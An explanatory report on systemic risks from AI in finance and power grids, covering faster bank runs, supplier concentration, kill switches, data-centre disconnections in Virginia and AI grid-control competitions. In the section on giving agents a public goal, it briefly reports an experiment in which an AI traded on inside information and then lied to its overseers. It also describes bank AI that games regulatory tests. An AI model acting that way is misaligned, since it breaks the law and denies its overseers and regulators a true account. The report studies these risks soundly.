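They then identify which of these five sources each of 11 existing properties of AI contributes to. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five. Concentration among suppliers and uniformity of models each contribute to four. Untested legal status contributes only to the lack of substitutes, because a court ruling could make a widely used tool unavailable.

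Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the number of links does not measure danger, since a property linked to two sources could do more harm than one linked to four. Their summary still lists the properties by number of links and calls this an order of importance. The analysis is best used as a checklist, because it gives no probabilities and most of the links also exist without AI. For example, risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies already supply more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems.

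Despite the dangers they list, they think existing policy tools are probably sufficient if regulators recalibrate them, although they base this on developments up to autumn 2025.

### Why a crisis could run faster

Danielsson and his co-author Andreas Uthemann make a more specific argument about speed. On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, a financial institution maximises profit. On the remaining day, its main aim is survival, and it must choose whether to run or stay. It does best to absorb the shock and perhaps buy what others are selling if the shock is not too serious, but if bankruptcy is a real possibility, it does best to sell, call in loans and withdraw funding before anyone else does. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura moved last and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

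AI can decide sooner than people can whether to stay in a market or pull out. Staying steadies the market, but if AI pulls out, Danielsson expects a crisis that used to take days or weeks to unfold in minutes or hours.

A hypothetical bank holds cash equal to 20% of its deposits, and the central bank needs a day to arrange an emergency loan. If customers withdraw 5% of the deposits each day, the cash lasts four days and the loan arrives in time. If their AI agents withdraw 5% each hour, the cash lasts four hours and the bank fails before the loan arrives. An agent that can work this out has good reason to withdraw money at the first sign of trouble. Faster withdrawals could therefore make crises more likely as well as shorter.

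Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that AI systems can coordinate without communicating. When one withdraws money, prices move, and the others treat the movement as information. If they keep learning from one another, they may end up absorbing shocks together or withdrawing together in a run, and shared models make a run more likely. In a simulated fund built by Anand and colleagues, Q-learning investors avoided most panics when returns were certain, but ran even when the fund was sound if it could default.

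The reasoning is plausible, but "minutes or hours" is an untested judgement. The argument also depends on agents being able to move money without approval. Breeden reports that consumers have so far used agents mainly for recommendations, while people still carry out the transactions. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that smartphones and social networks already let depositors withdraw money faster, even without AI. In the example, the bank fails because the loan takes a day, and a central bank could shorten that delay by agreeing the terms and collateral in advance.

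### Suppliers as shared points of failure

Of the 50 banks that Evident tracks, 40 have at least one application that runs on OpenAI's technology. This shows how widely banks use one supplier, but not how much they depend on it. Losing an AI research assistant for a day would slow down the 40 banks' analysts, whereas losing the systems that manage their cash may cause all the banks to stop paying one another.

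The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group drawn mainly from finance and technology firms, has looked into this dependence. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report that some members surveyed their professional network and found limited alternatives, particularly for models and computing power. The survey was informal, but it suggests that a bank that can switch from one company's model to another's may still depend on the same data centres.

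The best-known recent example of supplier dependence is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which was not an AI failure. The security company sent out a faulty software update that brought down millions of Windows computers, and people had to repair each one by hand. It was a common-mode failure, meaning that the computers stopped together because they had all received the same update, not because the fault spread from one to another.

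AI could make such accidents harder to avoid, because it is uncovering many software flaws that firms must patch. If every firm installs a patch at once, a faulty patch can disable all of them. Breeden warns that if some firms wait, attackers can work out the flaw from the patch and exploit it against them. She asks whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. Either would be a buffer against many kinds of failure, provided the backup did not rely on the same supplier.

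The effect of an outage also depends on when it happens. Danielsson argues that a cyberattack which is merely costly on a calm day could deepen a crisis on a day like 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing for cash. In a stressed market, other banks may take a missing payment as a sign that the sender is insolvent. A long record of absorbing such attacks is therefore weak evidence that the system will survive the next one. The same was true of the power lines in Zhang and Yağan's model.

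### Which measures are in force

The measures already in force mostly have purposes other than controlling systemic risk from AI.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, capital and liquidity rules, withdrawal charges at some funds | In force, not specific to AI |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | In force, covers critical technology suppliers |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, focuses on protecting individuals |
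| International sound practices for adopting AI | Consultation opened in June 2026 |
| Project Logos, a simulated market with AI investors | Research, still under way in June 2026 |
| Recalibrated capital rules, labels on products that use AI, a financial stake for AI suppliers in the outcome | Proposals by Cecchetti and colleagues |
| Public goals in agents' objectives, market-wide kill switches for AI | Ideas that Breeden has raised for research |

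DORA comes closest to a rule on AI suppliers. But Cecchetti and colleagues read it as covering only the suppliers' cloud computing, with the aim of keeping those services running, and not the systemic risks that the suppliers create. The international consultation comes from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries. The Board cannot make binding law, so its sound practices will have force only where national authorities adopt them.

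Labels would show customers that a fund uses AI, but not whether a hundred funds use the same model. Giving suppliers a financial stake is more promising, because a supplier that shared in the losses would have a reason to prevent them. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that this first requires clear rules on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

The UK parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden disagreed in a letter that the committee published in April 2026, citing the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations (Insurance Journal, 2026). The committee's criticism was partly fair, since simulations do not restrict what firms may do. But research is a reasonable first step when there is so little autonomous trading to regulate.

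### Project Logos

The Bank of England is running Project Logos with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are LLM agents. The researchers plan to compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and to find out what makes correlated decisions more or less common. A BIS summary sheet says the project also aims to examine amplification under stress and explore interventions that change the agents' behaviour. The BIS plans a proof of concept and a report, but its project page, last updated in June 2026, gives no results.

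Any test for amplification needs a comparison without AI. The rule-based managers provide one, but they may be a poor proxy for human managers. The selling program of 2010 followed a fixed rule and did worse than the traders who had handled similar orders before. LLM agents could therefore look safe compared with rule-based managers and still be riskier than the human managers they would replace.

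The BIS description does not specify whether the simulated managers can borrow. If they cannot, the experiment will leave out forced sales, as the fund-run game did. The experiment would also be more useful if it put several companies' models into one market, which Ross and colleagues did not do.

### Giving agents a public goal

Breeden suggests exploring whether agents' objectives could incorporate public policy goals. In principle, this would address the root problem, the narrow metric, and changing the objective worked in theory for Newman and colleagues' cautious forester.

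The fund-run game can test the idea. In the earlier example, with investments of strength 0.7, leaving pays 1 and staying pays between 0.92 and 1.4, depending on how many others leave. Each departure costs those who stay an extra 0.25 of assets. If every agent's objective subtracted this 0.25 from the payoff for leaving, agents would value leaving at 0.75, which is less than the lowest payoff for staying. They would therefore stay whatever the others did, so no panic could start and every investor would receive 1.4.

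For a weaker fund, the same objective costs the agent's owner money. At a strength of 0.45, staying pays 0.9 if nobody leaves, while leaving pays 1. The agent would still stay, because the penalty reduces the value it places on leaving to 0.75. Its owner would gain by secretly removing the penalty, and a regulator would struggle to detect the change. A withdrawal charge collected by the fund itself gives the agent the same incentive without this problem.

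Agents may also fail to follow their objective as intended. Danielsson cites an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI was told to obey securities law and maximise profits. It traded on inside information and then gave its overseers a false account. The study first appeared in 2023, and newer models may behave differently, but a regulator would need evidence of that before relying on such instructions.

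### Market-wide kill switches

Breeden also asks whether markets need a kill switch, which would restrict or halt everyone's trading at once if malfunctioning AI models made prices collapse. Simpler versions already exist in EU rules, which require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and on US exchanges, which halt the whole share market after a large fall. A new switch would add most to these safeguards if it could stop only AI traders.

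To use a switch that turns off AI trading agents, somebody would have to know which orders came from AI and decide within seconds that the models, rather than bad news, were at fault. If AI agents had placed most of the bids, switching them off would also remove most of the buyers, repeating the mistake of May 2010, when firms' automatic checks withdrew their share quotes.

According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some members also asked whether a kill switch could unintentionally disrupt critical functions, such as payments. The risk depends on how firms build their systems. A bank can shut down trading without stopping payments only if it does not use the same agent for both. The objection is strongest in a crisis, when a missing payment can start a run.

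The Consortium also discussed whether agents could act too quickly for kill switches to work. The June minutes record a recommendation to keep agents' actions within clearly defined limits. Limits set in advance don't depend on someone reacting in time. For example, a cap on how much an agent can sell per minute takes effect before anyone has diagnosed a fault, and the agent can still buy.

### Supervisors' own use of AI

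Central bankers also want to use more AI. Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, said that the Federal Reserve had been exploring AI in its own operations for some time. The law firm Orrick's summary of that speech, *Fed's Barr discusses AI adoption by banks and its risks* (2025), adds that he wanted central banks to speed up. Breeden suggests they could build a "digital twin" of the financial system to simulate how its participants interact. Cecchetti and colleagues describe an "arms race" with the private sector, in which supervisors who keep their conventional tools will be unable to see emerging risks.

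According to Danielsson, supervisors might fall behind because the rules for individual banks are public and fairly stable, so a bank's AI can search for the most profitable way to satisfy them. It might find a way to borrow that does not count as borrowing under the rules, or a portfolio that passes a stress test without being any safer. This can be legal. The reported figures then look safe while the risk grows, and banks with similar models may have similar hidden risks. People have always looked for gaps in the rules, but an AI's more thorough search should find more of them.

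Most authorities cannot build leading models and would have to buy the ones that banks use. Danielsson names one exception, the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model. A supervisor that uses the same model as the banks may miss the same dangers and wrongly treat agreement with the banks as confirmation. Using a different vendor would help only partly, because even the least similar models in Tieman and Markou's study shared more failures than chance would predict. Cecchetti and colleagues would like supervisors to develop their own AI infrastructure and share the cost.

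Supervisors have the advantage of seeing data from many firms. According to the Consortium's June minutes, correlated errors can spread slowly and become apparent only when firms are compared. The Bank of England already has experience with stress exercises in which firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others have done. It could ask the largest firms to run their AI models through the same hypothetical crisis, then count how many would sell at the same time. This would measure how similar the systems in use are on the decisions that matter, which no test of general knowledge can do.

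## Data centres that leave the power grid together

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and three times in about two years, many of them have switched to backup power almost simultaneously. Each event let observers count how many firms reacted alike to the same shock, which a financial supervisor would have to stage a test to measure. PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale power market in 13 states and Washington, D.C., puts the sudden loss of demand at about 1,500 MW on 10 July 2024, about the same on 17 February 2025, and about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, the most it has ever recorded. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW. None of the events caused a blackout.

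### Frequency, voltage and faults

All the generators on a grid spin in step. In North America, their speed makes the current alternate 60 times a second, or at 60 hertz (Hz). If demand suddenly drops, the generators meet less resistance and speed up, so the frequency rises everywhere on the grid.

Voltage is like the pressure in a water pipe, and it varies from place to place. Engineers express it relative to its normal value, so 1.07 "per unit" is 7% above normal. Devices called capacitor banks hold the voltage up near heavy loads. If those loads disconnect, the capacitors still boost the voltage, and it rises too high.

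A fault is usually a short circuit. The voltage in the surrounding area collapses until breakers at each end of the affected line disconnect it, normally within a tenth of a second. Many faults are brief, such as those caused by lightning or a falling branch, so the breakers then close again to test the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage nearby dips again. When the equipment works as designed, engineers call the event a "normally cleared fault" and expect customers to stay connected throughout, an ability called "ride-through".

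### Three dips in a minute

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid, published the fullest account of the first event, *Incident Review*, in January 2025. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt line. Circuit breakers tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, with the first attempt made from both ends at once. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time, falling to between 25% and 40% of its nominal level.

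When grid voltage dips, most data centres are designed to switch instantly to batteries and return to grid power once the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel that keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these sites back by hand. Some sites also have a control that counts dips. Typically, if it registers three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it manually. This is a reasonable precaution for a single building, since batteries can carry the load only briefly and repeated dips may be a sign of worse to come.

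About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the breakers' schedule interacted with the counters. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of this load. Bauer (2025) adds in *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, that about 60 separate connections lost between 2 and 85 MW each.

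A small change to the counter's setting would probably have prevented this. No 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would never have operated. But a site's owner would have needed to know the utility's schedule for testing the line to choose that setting with confidence.

### The two waves of July 2026

The third event began at 7:56 am, when a conductor pulled free of its sleeve. PJM and the local utility, Dominion, suspect that badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat, according to preliminary findings presented in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The timing was almost the same as in 2024.

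| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, then immediate test of the line | 0 and 0.5 seconds | Both within the first second or so |
| Second test, from each end | 16 and 21 seconds | 16 and 21 seconds |
| Third test, from each end | 76 and 82 seconds | 76 and 81 seconds |
| Main loss of demand | 1,260 MW at 16 seconds | 2,970 MW at 24 seconds |
| Second loss | – | 1,099 MW at 91 seconds |

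After the first event, NERC advised grid operators to consider voltage-sensitive loads when setting these schedules. The match suggests that, on this line at least, the schedule had not changed 18 months later. Changing it would have a drawback, since automatic tests restore power quickly after brief faults. PJM has not confirmed that dip counters were responsible in 2026, and says only that the cause was "likely" the sites' ride-through performance.

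The second wave matters most for systemic risk. According to PJM, the first departures pushed the voltage too high, which made other data centres leave. If so, each 100 MW that left in the first wave caused about 37 MW more to leave, and the event was a small cascade. The departures at the third dip in 2024 were instead a common-mode failure, because all those sites reacted to the same dips.

However, the second wave also came ten seconds after the last failed test of the line, so the dips themselves may explain it. The records do not fully agree. PJM's chart shows total demand reaching its lowest point almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave, and the two waves add up to slightly more than the net loss. Both organisations were still reviewing the event when they presented these findings.

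### Uptime as a narrow metric

Each data centre optimises its own uptime. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services but was writing in a personal capacity, explains why in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Switching to batteries costs a site almost nothing, whereas losing power to its computers is extremely expensive, so designers set the equipment to disconnect from the grid early. The Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit association of grid engineers, likewise says in a set of slides that ride-through design currently focuses on a site's internal reliability, usually by following a computer industry chart of the voltages that equipment can tolerate.

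The metric leaves out the effect on the grid. In the 2024 event, the average connection shed about 25 MW of load, which by itself would have raised the frequency by less than a thousandth of a hertz. No owner could have noticed the harm from a single disconnection or prevented the event by staying connected. The firms whose automatic checks withdrew their share quotes in May 2010 were in the same position.

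Many sites also have similar designs. Savalia reports that companies copied reference designs from one campus to the next as the industry grew, and that the resulting sites disconnected together. He compares the result to a protection system that no engineer would approve, with thousands of nearly identical devices and no agreed order in which they should act.

None of this logic is AI. A dip counter follows a fixed rule, as the selling program of 2010 did, and cannot detect that nearby counters follow the same rule. Not all of the load was AI computing either. According to Dominion's presentation, the area's two main clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, and the official accounts do not separate AI from other work. Other industries cause similar events. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) cites 25 sudden losses of 100–400 MW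 at cryptocurrency mines between late 2023 and early 2025. At a conference held by NERC (2026), the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, listed further events at single industrial sites.

AI is one of the main reasons data centres are growing so fast, and a larger cluster can remove more load from the grid when it disconnects. AI therefore probably amplifies the risk, but only by increasing electricity demand, as a boom in any other kind of computing would have done.

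### How close the grid came to harm

Operators and automatic equipment dealt with all three events. In July 2026, protective devices disconnected capacitor banks as the voltage rose, and nearby power stations automatically adjusted to bring it down. Within four minutes, Dominion had also connected two reactors, which lower voltage. PJM reduced generation, and the imbalance between supply and demand returned within its permitted limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standards allow. The data centres were back on grid power within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024.

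| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return of the load | Mostly after hours | Within 30 minutes |

The frequency was never close to a dangerous level. Zahedi and colleagues report that the grid operator SPP, which covers much of the central United States, expects large loads to run continuously at any frequency from 58.8 to 61.2 Hz. Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America, and 3,800 MW is a small part of its demand. The same loss would be more serious on a smaller grid. ERCOT has estimated that Texas, which has its own grid, could safely lose only about 2,600 MW at once.

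Voltage is the greater concern because its effects are local. The load lost in July 2026 was less than 4% of PJM's demand but 22% of the demand in Dominion's zone. In 2024 the voltage peaked at 1.07 per unit, which NERC judged too low to threaten reliability, though operators had to bring it back to normal. Rules ERCOT proposed in 2025 would require large sites to keep running at up to 1.10 per unit.

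PJM has described the 2026 event in increasingly serious terms. In August it reported no significant effect on reliability. In September, when it announced its first proposal for new rules, PJM (2026) quoted its head of system operations, David Souder, calling such events "unsustainable". In November, when it asked the federal regulator to approve the rules, PJM (2026) wrote of "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". The measurements support the August description of the event.

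The later warnings make more sense as warnings about growth. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. If the same proportion of a 40,000 MW total disconnected at once, the loss would be about 15,000 MW. That is higher than a realistic forecast, because a voltage dip affects only the sites near the fault, but growth concentrated in Northern Virginia would bring the real figure closer to it.

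### How overvoltage blacked out Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows what can happen when nothing stops a rise in voltage. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its factual report on the blackout that October.

In the half hour before the blackout, power flows and voltages on the grid went through two periods of oscillation, the first at about 0.6 cycles per second and the second at about 0.2. Operators calmed these oscillations, but some of their measures also tended to raise the voltage. Shortly before 12:33 pm, power plants in southern Spain began to disconnect, and the grid lost more than 2,000 MW of generation in about 20 seconds. At least some plants disconnected because the voltage had exceeded a protective limit. The grid had now lost plants that were holding the voltage down, so the voltage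 rose further and more plants disconnected. Less than half a minute after the first large plant disconnected, Spain and Portugal had separated from the rest of the European grid and lost power.

According to PJM, high voltage in Virginia made equipment disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage again, as in Spain. But Spain lost generators, so the frequency fell and supply could not meet demand, whereas in Virginia it was customers that disconnected, leaving a surplus that operators could reduce. Virginia's power stations also adjusted automatically to the voltage, which the rules for many Spanish wind and solar plants did not allow.

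The panel did not attribute the Iberian blackout to AI or data centres. The blackout is relevant because if enough data-centre load disconnected at once, it could, in principle, push the voltage past the limits of nearby generators, which would then disconnect too. ESIG lists cascading generator outages and a system-wide blackout among the possible results of poor ride-through. Nobody has published an estimate of how much load in Virginia would have to disconnect to start such a cascade.

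### Training runs that swing in step

Data centres can also disturb a grid while they stay connected. To train a large AI model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again. They use much more power when they calculate than when they exchange results, so the whole site's demand rises and falls with each cycle.

In its 2024 technical report on the Llama 3 models, Meta wrote that these swings in power use could reach tens of megawatts on a system of about 16,000 chips. The report's figures for batch size and processing speed imply that a training step for the largest model took roughly six seconds, a frequency of about 0.17 Hz. Large grids have natural oscillations, mostly between 0.1 and 2 Hz, and one of those in Spain before the blackout was close to 0.2 Hz. A load that varies at a grid's natural frequency can build up an oscillation, as small,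 well-timed pushes do with a child on a swing.

Researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published data from real training runs in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse and colleagues, 2025). They warn that swings at such critical frequencies could physically damage grid equipment, and compare three remedies:

- Software can give the chips pointless calculations while they wait. This is easy to introduce but wastes electricity.
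- Settings on the chips can limit how fast their power use changes and stop it from falling too low. This also wastes some electricity and can slow the training.
- Batteries or capacitors at the site can absorb the swings. They waste little, but somebody has to buy and install them.

A rough calculation suggests that storage need not be very large. Suppose 100,000 chips alternate between 1,000 and 500 watts, spending three seconds at each level. Their total demand then alternates between 100 and 50 MW. To hold it at 75 MW, the storage has to supply 25 MW for three seconds and then recharge. This requires about 21 kilowatt-hours of capacity, less than a typical electric car battery holds. The difficult part is delivering that energy so quickly and repeating the cycle for months. Nvidia has already added capacitors to the power supplies of one range of its servers, and claims this reduces peak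 demand by up to 30%.

Few grid rules cover this problem. Zahedi and colleagues compared seven utilities and grid operators, and only Southern Company set a numerical limit on how fast a site's demand may change in normal operation. That limit is 20 MW a minute, whereas the imaginary site's demand would change by 50 MW in a moment.

Unlike the dip counters, these swings come directly from AI training, although no AI decides to cause them. The metric is training speed, which again leaves out the effect on the grid. So far, engineers have measured this risk at individual sites, but nobody has traced a blackout to it.

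### Rules for staying connected

Until 2026, NERC could give orders to utilities and grid operators, but its standards did not apply to the data centres whose equipment was disconnecting. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid, ordered NERC to change this. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until the end of the year to file its first standards for computing sites and until March 2027 to plan the next ones.

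| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas ride-through rules | Large electronic loads must stay connected through specified disturbances | In force since August 2026 |
| NERC alert of May 2026 | Utilities and grid operators must report how they are managing computing loads | Responses were due in August 2026 |
| NERC standards, first phase | Sites and utilities must exchange data, and coordinate studies and protection settings | Sent to FERC in November 2026 |
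| NERC standards, second phase | Minimum ride-through | Expected in 2027 |
| PJM rules | Sites of 50 MW or more must ride through disturbances | Filed in November 2026 |

*NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reports that the first NERC standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They will help planners predict which sites would disconnect from the grid, but will not require any site to stay connected. NERC also narrowed the standards' scope during drafting, from a proposed minimum site size of 20 MW in April (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*) to 50 MW by August. Some of the connections that dropped out in 2024 lost as little as 2 MW, though several of them may belong to one large site.

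PJM's proposal would act sooner, introducing ride-through rules from 16 January 2027 and giving existing sites at least a year to comply. PJM claims that such rules would have reduced the effect of the July event if the sites had followed them. That seems likely, provided the rules cover repeated dips. A rule that covers only the depth and length of a single dip would not stop a site's dip counter from disconnecting it at the third dip. Dominion's requirements, which Zahedi and colleagues summarise, already required sites to stay connected while breakers tested a line several times. They did not prevent the 2026 event, possibly because many sites predated them.

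Data centres' return to grid power also needs rules, because thousands of megawatts of demand coming back at once would shock the grid again. ERCOT's 2025 proposal would require sites that stay connected to restore 90% of their demand within a second of the voltage recovering. Sites that disconnect would return at staggered times.

### What staying connected costs

Ride-through transfers some of the risk back to the data centres. Savalia describes the drawbacks in POWER Magazine but does not estimate what they would cost. Disturbances would reach further into a building than designers now allow. Owners would have to install fault recorders, share their settings with grid planners, and test sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% while the computers run. In some cases new settings are enough, but other changes take years, and some existing equipment cannot ride through at all. The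 Data Center Coalition, an industry group, has also told NERC that sites depend on their cooling equipment after a dip, so keeping the computers on is not enough.

Savalia nevertheless thinks the industry should accept ride-through for its own benefit. FERC has asked six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large loads, and one option is faster connection for sites that agree to reduce demand when asked. A company that drops its load without warning can hardly offer that flexibility. In return, he wants utilities to publish their schedules for testing lines so that data centres can set their equipment to match.

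Alan Cooper (2026) argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that Texas has proved that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing development. This is premature, because the first sites built to the Texas standard had not yet opened when he wrote. Cooper is also the chief executive of a company that develops power infrastructure and could benefit from demand for compliant equipment.

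Wind and solar farms are a better precedent. PJM says their electronics were also once set to disconnect during minor disturbances, and in 2019 it introduced voluntary guidelines for riding through them. Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually followed. Changing the settings on equipment already in use is slower than specifying them in advance, so Souder wants the requirements in place before new data centres connect.

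## AI that operates power grids

The dip counters in Virginia's data centres each protect a single site, but a program that controls the grid can have a wider goal, such as keeping every customer supplied. The best evidence that AI can do this comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), the aim was to encourage programs that run a simulated grid securely and at low cost. L2RPN is the strongest infrastructure example of AI as a stabiliser, but the evidence comes from simulations, and AI still decides very little in real control rooms.

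### How the competition works

In the main 2020 competition, which Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, a program ran a simulated grid for a week in steps of five minutes. Each step had four parts:

1. The program, or agent, receives the full state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the supply and demand at every junction.
2. It can try out an action in a simulator under present conditions, but it has no information about coming faults.
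3. It changes the connections inside a substation, changes the output of generators, or does nothing.
4. The simulator calculates the new flows. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn.

A substation is a junction where each line, generator and customer connects to one of two metal bars. Moving a line from one bar to the other changes the path of the current, and is much cheaper than changing the generators' output. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) explains that the simulator allows changes at only one substation per step, because simultaneous changes could interact unpredictably. Even so, agents in 2020 had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from.

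The game ended as soon as any customer lost power. The organisers converted the cost of running the grid into a score, with −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that never acts, and 80 for surviving the whole week. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by lowering running costs. An agent's final score was its average over 24 test weeks.

Unlike a data centre's uptime, this metric counts a failure anywhere on the grid, so the agent is like Newman and colleagues' forester, who owned the whole forest. However, the score does not depend on a blackout's size. An agent that left one town without power scored as badly as one that blacked out the whole grid at the same moment.

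### The 2020 results

The competition had two tracks. In the first, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the second, agents faced mixes of renewable and conventional generation that they had not trained on. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both, with scores of 59.3 and 51.1. The organisers' program of expert rules scored about 25 on the first track, and about 15 participants did better.

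Learning was only part of the reason. The runner-up on the second track scored 49.3 with a simple expert system that tested a list of 200 switching actions in the simulator. All top ten agents on each track also used the simulator to check actions before taking them.

In a simulation of a December morning, an opponent cut a major power line at 6 am. Baidu's agent took 20 actions over the next four hours, some in sequences of three to five, and was the only agent to keep the grid running. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The agent then failed after another attack, which they think a person could most probably have handled. They concluded that AI was better suited to assisting operators than to replacing them.

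### Survival in later tests

The grid from the first competition has since become easy. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) lists it as having 14 junctions and 20 lines, compared with 59 lines on one of the 2020 grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) reports tests on a 14-junction grid that last four simulated weeks. A basic reinforcement learning agent survived for 1.1% of that time, or about seven hours, and a more advanced one that could only adjust generators survived for 20.7%. An agent modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead through possible moves, survived for 98.43%. It did best when its reward depended only on survival.

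Very different blackout rates could produce the same average of 98.43%. If every run ended in a blackout about 11 hours early, the grid would have a blackout every four weeks. If 63 out of 64 runs finished and the other failed immediately, it would have a blackout about every five years.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports results from 100 test episodes of up to three weeks each. With no intervention, the grid lasted 5.5 days on average. A reinforcement learning agent kept it running for 13.5 days on average and completed 37 episodes. Simpler models trained to imitate this agent lasted about 16.4 days and completed 59 episodes, but the other 41 still ended in a blackout.

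Studies differ too much for their results to be ranked together. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), for example, uses a grid with 59 lines but stops each test after 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours at five minutes a step. Conventional methods also remain competitive. On smaller grids, *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) compares its agent with a program that simulates every candidate action one step ahead. On a grid with 118 junctions, it compares the agent with an adaptation of a 2023 competition winner that relies partly on hand-made safety rules. Neither comparison includes an experienced human crew.

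### Unfamiliar faults and larger grids

An earlier competition in 2020 had no opponent, so its agents had never trained against attacks. Marot and colleagues compare one of these agents with agents from the later competition.

| Program | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's winning agent, trained with attacks | 71 | 61 |
| Second-placed agent, trained with attacks | 64 | 52 |
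| Third-placed agent, trained with attacks | 74 | 45 |
| An earlier Baidu agent, trained without attacks | 58 | 19 |
| Simple baseline | 26 | 11 |

The earlier agent lost two-thirds of its score when the attacks began. The later agents did better even without attacks, but they also differed in other ways, so the training may not fully explain the improvement. The opponent attacked only single lines, whereas real lines fail together more often than chance would predict, so the attacks were milder than real failures in this respect.

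The agents also struggled with heavy demand and unusual generation. There were 9 weeks, out of the 24 with attacks, that no leading agent finished, and almost all of those 9 were in winter, when demand is high. On the other track, at least one agent finished each week in which renewables supplied 17% or 22% of the energy, but there were seven weeks at 27% or 32% that no agent finished. The 32% share was slightly outside the training range. Marot and colleagues judged that three of the seven weeks were impossible because many lines were already overloaded at the start.

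Larger grids are harder for AI to operate because each new substation adds possible combinations of connections. The common test grids have between 5 and 118 substations, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with major grid operators, says more realistic simulators are necessary before deployment.

### Running closer to the limits

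A grid owner can use better control to have fewer blackouts or to send more power over the same lines. In the earlier example of ten power lines, an owner whose controller cuts demand as soon as one line fails could run every line at 92 units instead of the safe limit of 90. The controller would then replace part of the buffer, and if it were out of service when a line failed, the other nine would fail too.

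There is little evidence so far that agents save money in this way. Nobody won any of the 20 points for lower running costs in 2020. But owners have a clear incentive to try, since NESO, which operates Britain's grid, says that finding the best arrangement of connections directly reduces the cost of balancing supply and demand.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* warns that an agent can earn a high total reward while lines are briefly overloaded. The simulator allows these overloads, but they leave less margin for a fault. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) therefore measures how often any line exceeds its limit and how often voltage leaves its permitted range, as well as how long the grid survives.

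### The OPA blackout model

Tests that last a few weeks leave out how a grid's owners respond to better control over many years. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch and David Newman built a model of this slower process long before the L2RPN competitions. They called it OPA, after the institutions behind it. As Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) explain in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, it repeats the following steps:

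1. A few lines fail at random.
2. The model rearranges generation to supply as many customers as possible.
3. Each line that overloads in the process may fail, with a fixed probability. If any do, the model returns to step 2.
4. When no more lines fail, the model adds up the demand that it could not supply. This is the size of the blackout.
5. Demand grows slightly, at a rate equivalent to about 2% a year.
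6. If there was a blackout, the lines involved get a little more capacity. The model also adds generating capacity when the reserve becomes too small.

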